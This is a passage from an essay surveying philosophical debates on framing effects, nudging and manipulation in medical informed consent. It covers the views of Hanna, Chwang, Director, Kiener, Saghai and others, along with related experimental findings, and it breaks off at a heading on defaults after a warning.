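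Gorin denies that there is always something wrong with manipulation. He describes a severely depressed patient whose illness stops her from making a decision she would endorse on reflection. Her doctor frames the options so that she makes it. Gorin thinks this is manipulation but not even *pro tanto* wrong, because she is responding poorly to reasons and the doctor is guiding her towards what her own reasons support. In another of his cases, a 90-year-old woman wants every treatment available. Her doctor has already decided not to give her one he considers futile, so he tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, and she "refuses". Both doctors use framing, but the second uses it to steer his patient away from what she wants and to disguise his decision as hers.

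Shlomo Cohen goes further in *An Elusive Concept* (2025), arguing that manipulation is pervasive and not even typically bad. He thinks it seems bad only because people think of the extreme cases. He counts using non-rational means to put an insecure person at ease as manipulation, and thinks social life depends on such acts. His disagreement with Baron is partly about what the word covers. If putting someone at ease in this way is manipulation, then a great deal of manipulation is harmless, and we still need to know what is wrong with the rest.

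Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself. When it is wrong, it is because the manipulator has infringed some other right of the person manipulated. It is hard to name a right that the cafeteria manager infringes by moving the fruit, since diners have no claim to a particular shelf arrangement. The surgeon's patient does have a relevant right, because he may not operate on her without her valid consent.

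## Framed information and informed consent to treatment

Suppose the heart patient agrees to the operation after hearing the survival rate, but would have refused after hearing the death rate. Is her agreement informed, and does it permit the surgeon to operate? Each figure implies the other, so it is hard to say what information she lacks. But it is also hard to believe that the surgeon's right to operate depends on which figure he mentioned.

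Doctors routinely influence treatment decisions. *Ethical considerations if doctors persuade patients* describes a study by Aliza Olive and colleagues of 70 meetings between doctors and the families of children in intensive care. The doctors nudged the families in 63 of the meetings, and gain framing was one of the methods they used.

### Agreeing and refusing at once

*Consent and the Problem of Framing Effects* (Hanna, 2011) rejects the simplest answer, that the surgeon may operate because the patient said yes. Someone might agree to "a routine treatment" but refuse it if he knew it was a blood transfusion. His agreement is invalid because he would withdraw it on hearing a more informative description. But the two descriptions of the heart patient's operation are equally informative, so neither overrides the other, and she seems to have waived her right under one and kept it under the other.

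Hanna concludes that the patient's consent is irrelevant to whether the surgeon may proceed. He thinks that if this is right, we may have to reconsider whether consent waives rights in the way people suppose.

This is hard to accept, because the argument seems to apply to refusals too. A patient who refuses surgery after hearing the death rate would have consented if she had heard the survival rate instead. If her answer is also irrelevant, her refusal does not protect her, and the surgeon could operate whenever surgery would do her good.

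Gelinas (2015), in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, replies that a tendency to change one's answer between equivalent frames does not by itself invalidate consent, though it may result from something that does. For example, if people understand a risk less well when it is given as a death rate rather than a survival rate, the two descriptions are not equally good, and the problem would be the patient's failure to understand the risk.

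Samuel Director, in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, also thinks Hanna expects too much of consent. He imagines a waiter who refuses to bring a customer the salad she ordered, because she would have ordered the steak if he had mentioned it. Many of our choices depend on trivial things, and other people must still respect them. Hanna could answer that wording, unlike a menu, *ought* not to affect the decision. Director replies that this comes close to saying that irrational choices don't count, but competent adults are entitled to make them. The waiter example shows that a choice can be valid even if it depends on something trivial, but consent to surgery may have to meet a higher standard than a lunch order.

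### Framing for the patient's good

Cohen (2013), in *Nudging and Informed Consent*, argues that nudges may allow doctors to fulfil both their duty to respect patients' decisions and their duty to do them good. These duties conflict when a patient is about to choose badly. A nudged patient still decides, but she is more likely to choose the treatment that is best for her. Cohen concedes that nudging can improperly exploit people's mental weaknesses. But some nudges exploit nothing, such as a deadline that makes patients think about a decision they would otherwise put off.

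Chwang points out that that defence does not cover framing, but Cohen has others. He borrows the philosopher Onora O'Neill's idea that informed consent exists to protect patients from coercion and deception. A surgeon who gives the true survival rate neither coerces nor deceives the patient. Chwang replies that a man who takes advantage of a woman's drunkenness to have sex with her may not have threatened or deceived her either, yet her consent is invalid.

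Cohen also argues that the patient actually wants the operation, whereas her refusal is only hypothetical. Chwang answers that the same is true of a patient whose doctor never mentioned a serious risk. She agreed and would have refused only if she had known about the risk, but her consent is still invalid. His replies show that Cohen's arguments would count some invalid consent as valid, but they do not yet show that framing is as serious a defect as drunkenness or ignorance.

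### Framing as a kind of ignorance

Chwang supports that comparison with the example of buying a bicycle. A shop can validly sell someone a bicycle without mentioning the risk of serious injury, even if the buyer would have refused had he known, but a surgeon who didn't mention such a risk would not have valid consent. Chwang suggests two reasons for the difference. Medical decisions usually have higher stakes, so it is more important that patients make them autonomously. Doctors also have knowledge that patients cannot easily acquire.

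He thinks both reasons apply to framing. A patient whose answer depends on the wording is reasoning inconsistently, which makes her choice less autonomous. Few surgeons are experts on framing, but a hospital can reasonably be expected to have such an expert on the medical team. So if ignorance invalidates consent to an operation, framing effects do too.

Unlike Hanna, Chwang thinks the problem has a solution. Doctors deal with ignorance by removing it, and they should remove framing effects too, which psychologists call debiasing. Framing no longer undermines the patient's consent once she would give the same answer however the surgeon worded the figures. The surgeon may not just guess what she would have said if wording did not affect her, just as he may not guess what an ignorant patient would have said if she had known the risks.

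Chwang doubts that giving both figures is enough. A patient might agree on hearing "90% survival, 10% mortality" and refuse on hearing "10% mortality, 90% survival", because she focuses on whichever figure comes first. Even a pie chart may not be neutral, since a patient whose eye is drawn to red might agree when survivors are shown in red and refuse when deaths are. He prefers explaining framing effects to the patient, or having her write down the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment.

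Some patients may change their answer with the wording even after a careful explanation. Chwang says that whether they can validly consent depends on the purpose of consent. If the purpose is to ensure fully rational decisions, these patients are incompetent to decide. If it is to give people a fair chance to refuse, the surgeon's honest effort to explain is enough. The first view would disqualify many ordinary adults, including some doctors. The second is more plausible, but it means that a patient can validly consent while still influenced by a frame.

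Debiasing also depends on the patient having a genuine preference to uncover. Chwang considers the possibility that she would consistently accept the operation if told to think like a scientist, and consistently refuse it if told to think like an insurance agent. He replies that there is no evidence that different methods have such different results. But if McKenzie and colleagues are right that many people have no settled preference in these cases, a debiasing method could make her choices consistent without bringing them closer to what she really wants.

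### Testing the remedies

Chwang may be too pessimistic about giving both figures. In DeKay's experiment, full descriptions of both options cut the framing effect by more than half. Peng, He and colleagues (2013), in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, gave a medical case to 404 first-year medical students in China. In the case, of every 100 cancer patients who had surgery, 50 died from the operation and 40 were alive after five years. Of every 100 who had radiation, none died during treatment and 20 were alive after five years. The students either chose for themselves or advised a patient, answering on a scale from 1 (confident in radiation) to 6 (confident in surgery). The table gives their average answers.

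| | Survivors only | Survivors and deaths | Deaths only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choosing for oneself** | 2.64 | 2.56 | 2.28 |
| **Advising a patient** | 3.41 | 3.03 | 2.16 |

Only the students who gave advice showed a clear framing effect. Among them, adding deaths to the survival figures lowered the average by 0.38, which could have been due to chance, while giving deaths alone lowered it by 1.25. Peng and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Armstrong and colleagues showed people graphs of survival, mortality or both. Those who saw only mortality were less likely to prefer preventive surgery than either of the other groups. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, includes a similar result for a choice between a more toxic, more effective treatment and a milder one.

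In these studies, people who got both figures chose much like people who got only the survival figures. This is somewhat reassuring about the heart patient, who might well have agreed after hearing both, but more worrying for patients who hear only the death rate. However, Peng and colleagues mentioned the survivors of surgery before the deaths and did not test the reverse order, so their students may just have focused on the first number.

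Yeo thinks there is evidence against such order effects, and cites Peters and Levin's *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect* (2008). Peters and Levin also found that people who were less good with numbers responded strongly to the frame itself, beyond how attractive they found each option. People who were good with numbers chose almost entirely according to how they had rated the options. A surgeon should therefore be especially careful with patients who find percentages difficult. Even if order has some effect, that is a poor reason to leave a figure out, since a patient who hears both can at least compare them.

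Making people write down their reasoning has had mixed results in reducing framing effects. Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues (2008), in *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, gave 102 undergraduates three imaginary medical decisions. Two of these produced a framing effect in the control group, but neither did among students who first listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment. LeBoeuf and Shafir found that framing effects survived when people had to justify their choices.

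This may be because someone can justify a choice with reasons the frame has already brought to mind, whereas listing the disadvantages of the treatment she favours makes her look for others. Similarly, the light-bulb default in Dinner and colleagues' study lost most of its effect when people began with the reasons against it. Still, Almashat and colleagues had only about 50 students in each group, too few to show that the framing effect had gone completely, and none of them was ill. In *Nudging, Bullshitting, and the Meta-Nudge*, Gelfand warns that listing disadvantages takes time and that patients under stress may not want to do it.

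### The couch and the operation

Director thinks consent does not require debiasing at all. His main example is a furniture seller who truthfully tells a customer that 90% of couches of a certain kind last more than five years. The seller knows that this will sell more couches than saying that 10% don't. The customer buys one, and nobody would deny that she consented. Director sees no reason why the same kind of framing should invalidate consent to surgery.

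Director considers several differences between the two cases. Doctors know far more than their patients, operations can have high stakes, and patients tend to defer to doctors. But car dealers also know more than their customers, buying a house can have high stakes too, and people also defer to lawyers and mechanics. Doctors do have a special duty to act for their patients' good, but Director thinks this affects whether a doctor has behaved well, not whether the patient has consented. A doctor who framed the options against his patient's interests would wrong her, but on one common view of autonomy her consent would still be valid.

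Chwang's bicycle example shows a weakness in the analogy, since consent that is good enough for a sale may not be good enough for an operation. Steven Joffe and Robert Truog attribute this difference to the doctor's role as an adviser. A customer expects a seller to put his goods in the best light, whereas a patient relies on the surgeon's description to find out what she is agreeing to.

Director accepts that doctors have a special duty to inform, but argues that framing does not breach it because both figures give the same information. His argument therefore depends on this claim as well as the couch example. He also denies that consent requires the surgeon to warn the patient about framing. He thinks the warning would not change her decision, and so is no more relevant than the operating room number.

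But a patient may be entitled to hear about a serious risk even if she would accept the operation anyway. And by Director's own test, the missing death rate is relevant whenever hearing it would change her mind. His argument is stronger against requiring doctors to teach patients psychology than against requiring them to give both the survival and death rates.

### When the figures themselves mislead

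Yeo challenges the claim that the two figures give patients the same information. If Mandel is right that people often read such numbers as minimums, "10 in 100 die" may suggest that more than 10 die, and "90 in 100 survive" that more than 90 survive. Yeo considers how misleading this could be. In the most extreme version, the patient thinks every number from the minimum up to 100 is equally likely. She would then expect

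Someone who hears the death rate would estimate (10 + 100) / 2 = 55 deaths, while someone who hears the survival rate would estimate (90 + 100) / 2 = 95 survivors, or 5 deaths.

The true number is 10, so she would overestimate it by 45 in one case and underestimate it by 5 in the other. Real patients probably stay much closer to the figure they hear. But if they make even a mild version of this mistake, the survival rate misleads them less than the death rate does, which would fit the results of Peng and colleagues.

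Yeo therefore holds that a doctor who gives one bare figure breaches a duty to disclose medically relevant facts and may not get informed consent. Director cannot avoid this by defining frames as logically equivalent, because what matters is what patients take the words to mean. Yeo would allow a misleading frame only if it is reasonably effective, it is necessary to prevent great harm or greatly increase the patient's autonomy, and no honest method would work as well. A surgeon can usually use an honest method instead, by arguing for the operation.

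Yeo responds to the failed replications of Mandel's work by arguing that a reasonable suspicion of misleading patients is enough when the surgeon can avoid doing so by adding "exactly" or giving both figures. That is fair, since either change takes little effort, but a suspicion is a weaker reason to declare a patient's consent invalid than to change how doctors talk.

There is better evidence of misunderstanding in the lung-cancer problem devised by McNeil and colleagues. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, noticed that its figures for deaths during treatment, by one year and by five years are running totals. Someone who takes them as separate groups will add them up and get

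10 + 32 + 66 = 108 deaths for surgery, and 0 + 23 + 78 = 101 for radiation.

Adding these death figures together makes surgery look worse, although the correct five-year totals are 66 deaths with surgery and 78 with the other treatment. Nobody would make this mistake with the survival figures by adding the 34 patients alive after five years to the 90 who survived the operation. Macchi and Zulato gave 180 Italian students either the original wording or a version that gave only the new deaths in each period ("22 more", "34 more"). The table shows how many chose surgery.

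| | Survival frame | Mortality frame |
|---|---|---|
| **Original wording** | 64.4% | 22.2% |
| **Clearer wording** | 73.3% | 71.1% |

The framing effect nearly disappeared. In another experiment, 430 people saw only death figures. Of those given running totals, 52% thought the numbers were wrong, compared with 11% of those given the clearer version. Many people who chose radiation after seeing the running totals cited its long-term results, which are in fact worse.

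A patient who chose radiation for that reason would not have given informed consent on any ordinary view, and clearer numbers would solve the problem. But Macchi and Zulato's explanation may not cover every case. They note that Almashat and colleagues found a framing effect even when listing the deaths in each period separately. The explanation also cannot account for the heart patient's reaction, because her surgeon gave her one figure and she had nothing to add up.

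### Indifference to the truth

Simkulet, in *Nudging, informed consent and bullshit*, objects to the doctor's attitude rather than to the figures. The argument draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a liar wants people to believe what he says, while a bullshitter does not care whether they believe it as long as his words have the effect he wants. Frankfurt's example is an orator who praises the Founding Fathers only to make the audience think he is a patriot. Simkulet argues that a doctor who nudges similarly wants the patient to choose a certain treatment whether or not he understands what she tells him, so she has not really tried to inform him and cannot assume that his consent is informed.

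Simkulet objects most clearly to a technique that Cohen defends, in which a doctor offers so much detail that the patient becomes impatient and takes the first acceptable option. He does not object to sincere recommendations or appropriate framing, which he thinks give patients reasons and so are not nudges. If a doctor describes untreated rabies so soothingly that the patient feels no alarm, the patient has not understood the danger, and a more frightening description would inform him better. Hurshman (2025) makes a related case in *Nudging as informing* but keeps the word "nudge", arguing that some nudges help patients appreciate what matters by drawing their attention to it.

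Gelfand replies that people can nudge without being indifferent to the truth. A doctor might describe the best treatment first because she knows that many patients stop listening once they hear of one that is good enough. She still wants the patient to believe her description, because believing it will lead him to choose the treatment. Likewise, the surgeon who tells the heart patient the survival rate may want her to believe it.

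Gelfand also argues that consent can be valid even if the doctor lied at some point. He imagines a doctor whose patient is not taking his cancer seriously. To get his attention, she tells him that chemotherapy will be miserable and give him only three months to live. Once he is listening, she admits that she exaggerated and gives the real figure of six to eight months, and he chooses chemotherapy. Gelfand thinks the patient's consent is valid, even if she should not have lied.

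If he is right, whether consent is informed depends on what the patient understands when he decides, not on whether the doctor is sincere or indifferent. But Gelfand's doctor corrected the false impression before her patient decided. If the survival rate has made the heart patient too optimistic about the operation, her surgeon still has to correct that impression before she signs.

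## When a nudge makes consent involuntary

A patient who knows all the figures may still agree only because of how the surgeon asked. Suppose the surgeon gives the heart patient both rates, explains the alternatives and checks that she has understood. He then asks for her answer at once, late in the evening, in front of children who want her to have the operation. She is competent and informed, so any flaw in her consent must be that it was involuntary. His choice of time and place is neither a threat, which would have made her consent involuntary, nor a good argument, which would not.

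### Three tests

Philosophers who accept some nudges usually require that a nudge be easy to resist, be transparent, or respect people's rationality. They proposed these tests mainly for government policy, but each seems relevant to consent. A patient who could easily have refused seems to have had a real choice. If she can see what the surgeon is doing, she can take it into account. And if she reached her decision by sound thinking, it seems to be her own, even if someone else prompted that thinking.

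The most detailed account of resistibility comes from Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*. He argues that leaving every option open is not enough to preserve freedom of choice, because an influence can control someone without removing any options. She must also be able to refuse without effort if she does not want what the influencer wants. According to Saghai, she has this ability when

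- she can notice the pressure,
- she can inhibit the tendency it has triggered in her, and
- neither the influence nor her circumstances seriously weaken these two capacities.

A person can notice a nudge without being told about it. Saghai cites evidence that people unconsciously monitor their own behaviour and become alert when it clashes with their aims, at least if those aims are strong and settled. If people can't easily resist an influence, he calls it a "prod" instead of a nudge. His example is a television advertisement for a drug in which a monotonous voice lists the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people. Viewers can resist it, but the pictures make this harder by distracting them from the list.

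How often people notice nudges seems to depend on how researchers ask. Few customers noticed the food placement in the experiment by Kroese and colleagues. In *The role of attention and health goals in nudging healthy food choice*, which used more specific questions, 75% of the people who saw a nudge said they had paid attention to it. But eye tracking showed no difference in attention between them and a control group. A shopper can also look at a picture without realising that it is meant to influence her. There is less evidence on inhibition. De Ridder and colleagues cite initial research in which people with little self-control were somewhat less responsive to nudges than others, although one might expect them to be the easiest to nudge.

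Saghai's last condition is hard to meet in a hospital. He lists time pressure, stress, fatigue, anxiety, distraction, mental load and submission to perceived authority as things that weaken the two capacities. A patient who has just learned that she may die could be experiencing most of them. In the landlord experiment, a memory task did not strengthen the default, which suggests that mental load may matter less than he assumes. But the participants were choosing thermostats, so the result may not apply to patients making medical decisions.

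The test also gives no result when someone had no preference before the nudge, since it depends on whether she could easily have refused if she had wanted to. Saghai accepts this and does not count influences on such people as nudges, though he doubts that these influences are necessarily controlling. But the heart patient and many of the seriously ill patients who filled in Halpern's advance directives may have had no prior preference.

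In *Should ‘nudge’ be salvaged?*, Wertheimer imagines a man with diabetes who ignores advice to exercise until someone tells him that the disease can cause impotence. Because the warning made him want to exercise, it is unclear whether it controlled him. Wertheimer also asks whether an influence can be easy to resist if hardly anyone resists it. Saghai could say that it can, since people may be able to refuse and still almost always prefer to agree, but then a nudge's success rate cannot show whether it is easy to resist.

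The other two tests come in several versions. Some philosophers, such as Bovens, want people to be able to see each particular nudge, while others ask for openness about the general practice or the nudger's intention. The rationality test usually concerns how someone decides, not what she decides, so a patient who picks the best treatment by tossing a coin has not decided rationally. Some versions of this test rule out any nudge that harnesses irrationality, in Douglas's terms, while others rule out only nudges that leave the patient deciding less rationally.

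### Betty and Alan

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener doubts that these tests can settle whether medical consent is voluntary. He gives one case where consent seems valid even though the influence fails all three tests, and another where consent seems invalid even though the influence passes them all. If he is right, passing the tests is neither necessary nor sufficient for voluntary consent.

Kiener calls the first case Racial Bias and bases part of it on a real patient. Betty has early cervical cancer, which surgery would almost certainly cure. She refuses because she feels well and thinks that people with cancer feel ill. She also distrusts her doctor because he is black. Kiener adds the fictional detail that Betty regards white men from her own religious community as almost infallible. Knowing this, the doctor asks a nurse who fits that description to tell her to take the medical evidence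 very seriously and then make up her own mind. The nurse says nothing more. Betty looks at the evidence, realises how stubborn she has been and agrees to surgery because it will cure her.

In the second case, TV Bully, Alan is known for saying that everyone has a duty to volunteer for medical research, but he has never volunteered himself because he hates medical procedures. Carl, a researcher with a grudge against him, secretly arranges for them both to appear on a live television programme, where he asks Alan to join his trial. With the audience waiting, Alan says yes. Kiener stipulates that refusing would have done Alan no extra harm, because the public expected him to decide within weeks anyway.

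| | Betty | Alan |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to resist?** | No, she would believe almost anything the nurse told her | Yes, he is an experienced guest who knows how to dodge questions |
| **Transparent?** | No, she does not know why the team chose this nurse | Yes, he knows Carl well and sees at once what he is doing |
| **Respects rationality?** | No, a man's race, sex and religion are no guide to his medical judgment | Yes, he considers whether to give in before he answers |
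| **Kiener's verdict** | Valid consent | Invalid consent |

Kiener's verdict on Betty depends on why she agrees. If she had thought the nurse was telling her to have the operation and simply obeyed, he accepts that her consent might be invalid. In his version, the nudge only led her to look at the evidence, and she agreed because of what she found there.

A defender of the tests can use the same distinction against Kiener. Nobody nudged Betty into consenting. Once she was looking at the evidence, she could easily have refused, she knew what was persuading her, and she was reasoning well. Kiener replies that nudging people towards evidence can also invalidate their consent, as when a doctor makes some facts salient and keeps others in the background. But that patient's consent may be invalid because she is poorly informed, a problem Kiener has set aside to isolate voluntariness. Betty's case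 therefore supports applying the tests to the decision itself more than it supports abandoning them.

One could also deny that Alan's case passes. Kiener suggests Alan agrees partly because he is tired after a long day, and Saghai's account excludes influences that exploit fatigue and time pressure. Alan sees through Carl's tactics in the studio, but Carl hid the plan that brought Alan there. Kiener himself says Carl made Alan's decision worse by cutting short his deliberation, so the case fails any rationality test that forbids making people decide less well.

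Kiener answers that even if Alan found it hard to refuse, this would not explain why his consent is invalid. Suppose someone who badly needs money for her mortgage is offered a million pounds for her sofa. She can hardly refuse, but she sells it voluntarily. If the buyer instead threatens to beat her, the sale is invalid, even if she is brave enough to find the threat easier to resist than the money. Wertheimer makes a similar point about offers that are too good to refuse, and concludes that freedom depends on how an influence works and not on its strength.

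This is a good reply on resistibility, but it does not show that Carl's conduct passes the other two tests. The verdict on Alan's consent is also less certain than Kiener suggests. If Alan went to the clinic a week later, heard about the trial in private and signed the form, few people would say that the television programme had invalidated his consent. The verdict is most plausible if Carl treats Alan's answer on air as sufficient consent.

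### Justifying the nudge to the patient

Kiener keeps the tests but gives them a smaller role. If an influence is hard to resist, that is a warning sign that someone may be exerting illegitimate control, although the sofa example shows that the sign can be misleading. Transparency is useful as a thought experiment, in which the doctor asks whether the patient would have good reason to resent what he had done if he told her about it. In both cases, Kiener thinks what matters is whether the doctor could justify the influence to her.

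He therefore proposes that a nudge invalidates medical consent if and only if it cannot be justified to the person consenting. The doctor must have a good answer to the question "Why may you, as my doctor, obtain my consent in this way?" The patient need not ask it, and the doctor need not answer aloud. A good answer has to satisfy three principles:

- *Trusted partner*: the doctor acts in ways that he could reveal without causing justified resentment, and does not abuse his greater power.
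- *Equal moral standing*: he respects the patient's right to form, revise and pursue her own idea of a good life.
- *Assisted decision-making*: he helps her to decide and does not illegitimately control her decision.

The team could tell Betty that they chose the nurse because Betty would not otherwise have considered facts that mattered to her health. Carl could not give a similar answer, because he wanted a recruit and wanted to embarrass Alan. The surgeon asks the heart patient for her decision in front of her children. He acts well if he does this because she wanted them there, but badly if he is counting on her not wanting to disappoint them.

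The question concerns only what the doctor owes the patient. Betty's own doctor might object that the hospital should not have worked around her racism by sending a white man. That objection bears on whether the hospital acted rightly, but it does not make Betty's consent invalid.

Kiener thinks a nudge can make consent invalid even when the doctor means well. He discusses a real case in which a woman refused vaccines because of conspiracy theories. A doctor asked her whether anti-vaccine propaganda might be a Russian or Chinese plot to weaken Americans' health. She was shocked, and agreed to the vaccine. If the question made her see that her way of thinking could support any conclusion, it improved her reasoning, and Kiener thinks her consent is valid. If she merely adopted the new theory and the doctor encouraged this, Kiener thinks her consent is invalid, even though the vaccine was good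 for her. By contrast, Moti Gorin and colleagues allow doctors to nudge patients towards their best interests, judged by a professional standard, when open conversation cannot reduce the patients' biases. Kiener takes this view to permit the nudge in both versions of the case.

Doctors may be poor judges of which nudges they could justify to patients. *Nudging in the clinic* reports an experiment in which doctors' ethical attitudes to medical nudges differed significantly from patients', and warns that doctors may underestimate the harm to consent and trust. Kiener's test depends on whether a patient's resentment would be justified, not on whether she would feel any, so a survey of patients cannot settle the answer. But a doctor who imagines on his own how he would justify a nudge to a patient will probably judge himself too leniently.

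### Consent obtained by wronging someone

Kiener's proposal resembles David Owens's view that consent fails when someone obtains it by wronging the person who gives it. Owens (2011) argues in *The possibility of consent* that people have an interest in controlling their own and others' rights and obligations, apart from their interest in what happens. Renzo (2022) gives the example in *Defective Normative Powers* of someone who lets a friend use her car as a gesture of friendship, which has value even if the friend never drives the car. On Owens's view, a person who wrongs the owner to get this permission cannot rely on it.

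Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, supports a version of this view by comparing two threats. In the first case, a customer tells a struggling club owner that he will stop coming unless she lets him into the VIP area. Losing his business would cost the club $1,000, so she lets him in, and her consent is valid. In the second case, he threatens to spread false rumours that would also cost the club $1,000. Her consent is then invalid, although the pressure on her is the same. Dougherty concludes that she acts just as voluntarily in both cases, and that the validity of her consent depends on whether the customer is permitted to make the threat.

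But not every wrong makes consent involuntary. Suppose the customer had promised never to make even legitimate threats, and then threatened to stay away. He wrongs the owner by breaking his promise, but Dougherty thinks her consent to let him in is still valid. Dougherty therefore requires her complaint to be about how the threatened penalty affects her reasons for agreeing. She must also have agreed because of the penalty.

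Dougherty writes about penalties, which nudges don't impose, but Kiener's formula seems to need the same repairs. A surgeon might promise a patient never to nudge her, then put the leaflet about the operation on top of the pile. He cannot justify this to her, because he gave his word. Yet if she reads all the leaflets and chooses the operation for good reasons, her consent is surely valid. Under a better formula, a nudge would invalidate consent when the patient agrees because of it and has a justified complaint about how it affected her decision.

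### An ordinary default

Most clinical nudges are more ordinary than Kiener's examples. Saghai describes a policy where patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people, receive the generic version of a drug unless they ask for the brand. Its main purpose is to contain costs, but it also helps patients who would like the generic and do not know its name. Saghai counts it as a nudge, assuming patients face no penalty for asking for the brand.

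A doctor could justify this default to a patient by saying that the two versions work equally well, the generic saves public money and she can have the brand by asking. She may prefer the brand, but she has no good reason to resent the arrangement. Suppose instead that she once told the doctor this generic made her ill, and he relies on her not recognising the name. Or suppose the clinic secretly earns a bonus for every generic it prescribes, and the doctor would otherwise have recommended the brand. In either case she has a complaint about how he got her agreement, although the form is the same and asking for the brand is just as easy. Kiener's approach can distinguish these cases from the first, which a test based only on the effort of refusing cannot do.

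Kiener's account has more trouble when someone other than the doctor set the default. An insurer might set the prescribing software to favour a drug that suits its budget, without the doctor's knowledge. Kiener asks the person who receives consent to justify her own influence, and this doctor has exerted none. But Dougherty argues that threats by third parties can also invalidate consent. If a bully threatens to smash a woman's glasses unless she asks a stranger to pinch her, and the stranger knows about the threat, the stranger may not take her request as permission. By analogy, a doctor who knows what the insurer has done should not rely on the patient's silence.

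The case is harder when the doctor does not know what the insurer has done. Renzo points out that consent also protects the person who receives it, by giving them a fair chance to avoid wronging anyone. Even a careful doctor would not have that chance if an insurer's hidden choice could make her patient's consent invalid. One could say that the consent is invalid and the doctor blameless, or that the patient's complaint is against the insurer alone. Kiener's account leaves both answers open.

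### Circularity and professional roles

Kiener's test could seem circular. On this test, consent is invalid because the doctor obtained it wrongly, but perhaps he obtained it wrongly only because the consent was invalid. Dougherty answers this worry for threats by separating whether consent gives someone permission from whether that person may use a threat to get it. We can answer the second question from a general account of how people may influence each other. For example, it is wrong to control people by threatening to smash their glasses, whether the aim is to get their consent or to make them leave a party.

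The same answer can be given for nudges, but it explains less, because people disagree much more about which nudges are wrong. Kiener's third principle forbids illegitimate control, which he defines as pressure that violates a claim the patient has on the doctor. This definition is not circular, but it does not specify which claims patients have. Doctors get more practical guidance from his examples, which include penalising a patient for refusing, shaming her, distracting her, and exploiting her tiredness or anxiety. Even these need interpretation, because Betty's team exploited a weakness in her thinking and Kiener approves, on the grounds that they used it to make her consider the facts.

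Another worry is that the test makes voluntariness depend on the job of the person seeking consent. Kiener derives his principles from what doctors owe patients, and he admits that consent obtained by Carl's methods might count as voluntary outside medicine. If a charity worker used the same tactics to get Alan to join a sponsored swim, Alan would be under the same pressure and might think the same thoughts, yet his agreement could be valid. This makes more sense if "voluntary" describes whether the other person may rely on Alan's answer than if it describes his state of mind, since a researcher who wants to experiment on his body has to meet a higher standard. The two threats to the club owner support this reading, though on Dougherty's use of the word we should then call Alan's consent to the experiment voluntary but invalid.

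### Keeping nudges out of consent

In *Doctors, Patients, and Nudging in the Clinical Context*, Ploug and Holm prefer to keep nudging and informed consent separate. They distinguish three positions on how the two relate and argue that none adequately protects patients' autonomy. They accept that nudging may do good, but think that nudging and informed consent are valuable in different domains. A hospital following this approach might put fruit at eye level in its canteen but keep nudges out of conversations about surgery.

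A boundary is attractive because doctors need not judge their own excuses. But a strict one would stop the nurse from speaking to Betty, who would then probably die of a curable disease. Doctors would also find it hard to follow, since those studied by Olive and colleagues nudged families in most of their meetings. Some programmes also fall on both sides of the boundary. *To nudge or not to nudge* examines how Denmark enrols women in breast screening, which is both a public health policy and a medical procedure on an individual.

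Saghai also varies the standard, but according to how much a choice matters to the course of someone's life. He thinks some decisions about reproduction and the end of life should be as free as possible from others' control, so even an easily resistible nudge may be too much. For many everyday choices, he would allow influences stronger than nudges. Wertheimer objects that tax relief for parents affects whether people have children, and doubts that this makes the relief wrong. Saghai could reply that a tax rule leaves a couple to weigh the money for themselves, unlike a doctor who steers them during a consultation.

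### Many nudges over many years

Someone using any of these approaches can approve a nudge without considering how many others the same person encounters. In *Are Health Nudges (Dis)Empowering?*, Tengland (2026) asks how nudges affect people over time. He defines empowerment as an increase in a person's control over what determines her well-being. Better health contributes to empowerment, so a nudge that starts a habit of walking may empower someone a little. But he thinks nudges add little to people's knowledge, skills or confidence, because people learn from what they do deliberately. He also fears that frequent nudging could weaken their ability to deliberate, especially about matters where they have no clear preference.

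Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen are more optimistic. They argue, much as Schmidt does, that a nudge can support someone's rationality by helping her get what she thinks best. Tengland answers that getting what she wants does not make her any better at reasoning. He also doubts Thomas Schramme's claim that resentment of nudges may harm people's health. He argues that people cannot resent nudges they don't notice, and that they often approve of nudges when asked.

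Tengland concedes that bypassing deliberation does not prove that people lose the ability to deliberate. He relies mainly on general claims that unused habits of thought weaken, and on a comparison with smartphones and social media, whose designers use similar techniques to hold people's attention for hours a day. But a bowl of fruit by the till demands far less of people. To test whether nudges weaken deliberation, researchers would have to follow people who encounter many nudges and people who encounter few, and compare how well they make decisions without nudges.

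Removing the nudges might not help either. *NUDGING FOR HEALTH* points out that people would still face random influences, which may serve their interests as autonomous people no better than deliberate ones. Tengland partly allows for this by accepting nudges where someone has to arrange the options anyway, as in a canteen, and objecting more to optional ones such as coloured food labels. But coloured labels also tell shoppers something about the food, so they may do more for people's ability to choose than a shelf that somebody had to arrange.

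If Tengland's fear proved correct, none of the three tests could detect the effect on consent. A patient might lack the practice she needs in making up her own mind when she faces a nudge that she could easily have resisted ten years earlier, from a doctor who could fully justify it to her. Her consent would still be valid unless she had fallen below the ordinary standard of competence, which is low enough that most people who rarely deliberate still meet it.

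## Disclosure, training and prior agreement as safeguards

A doctor or official who wants to nudge people without undermining their consent could warn them about the nudge, train them to decide well despite it, or get their agreement beforehand. Researchers have mostly tested warnings, which change people's choices less than one might expect.

### Announcing a policy and revealing a nudge

Bovens distinguishes two kinds of openness, which Pajmon and Strle explain in *The Transparency of Nudging*. A government offers "type transparency" if it announces that it uses a technique, such as setting defaults. "Token transparency" means that people can recognise each nudge when they meet it. Bovens thinks an announcement is not enough, because subliminal advertising would not become acceptable if a government admitted to using it. But he also thinks requiring a notice on every nudge would be too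 demanding. As a compromise, he proposes that anyone looking out for a nudge should be able to spot it.

An announcement lets voters hold officials to account, but it does little for someone facing a particular nudge. A page on the hospital's website saying that surgeons sometimes choose figures for their effect would hardly help the heart patient. A driver who brakes for cracks painted on the road discovers the trick only after it has worked. She may recognise it the next time, but a patient usually has an operation only once.

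Bovens suspected that disclosing nudges would make them less effective, writing that they "work best in the dark". If pupils knew why the school had rearranged the cafeteria, they might go back to the less healthy food.

### Defaults after a warning

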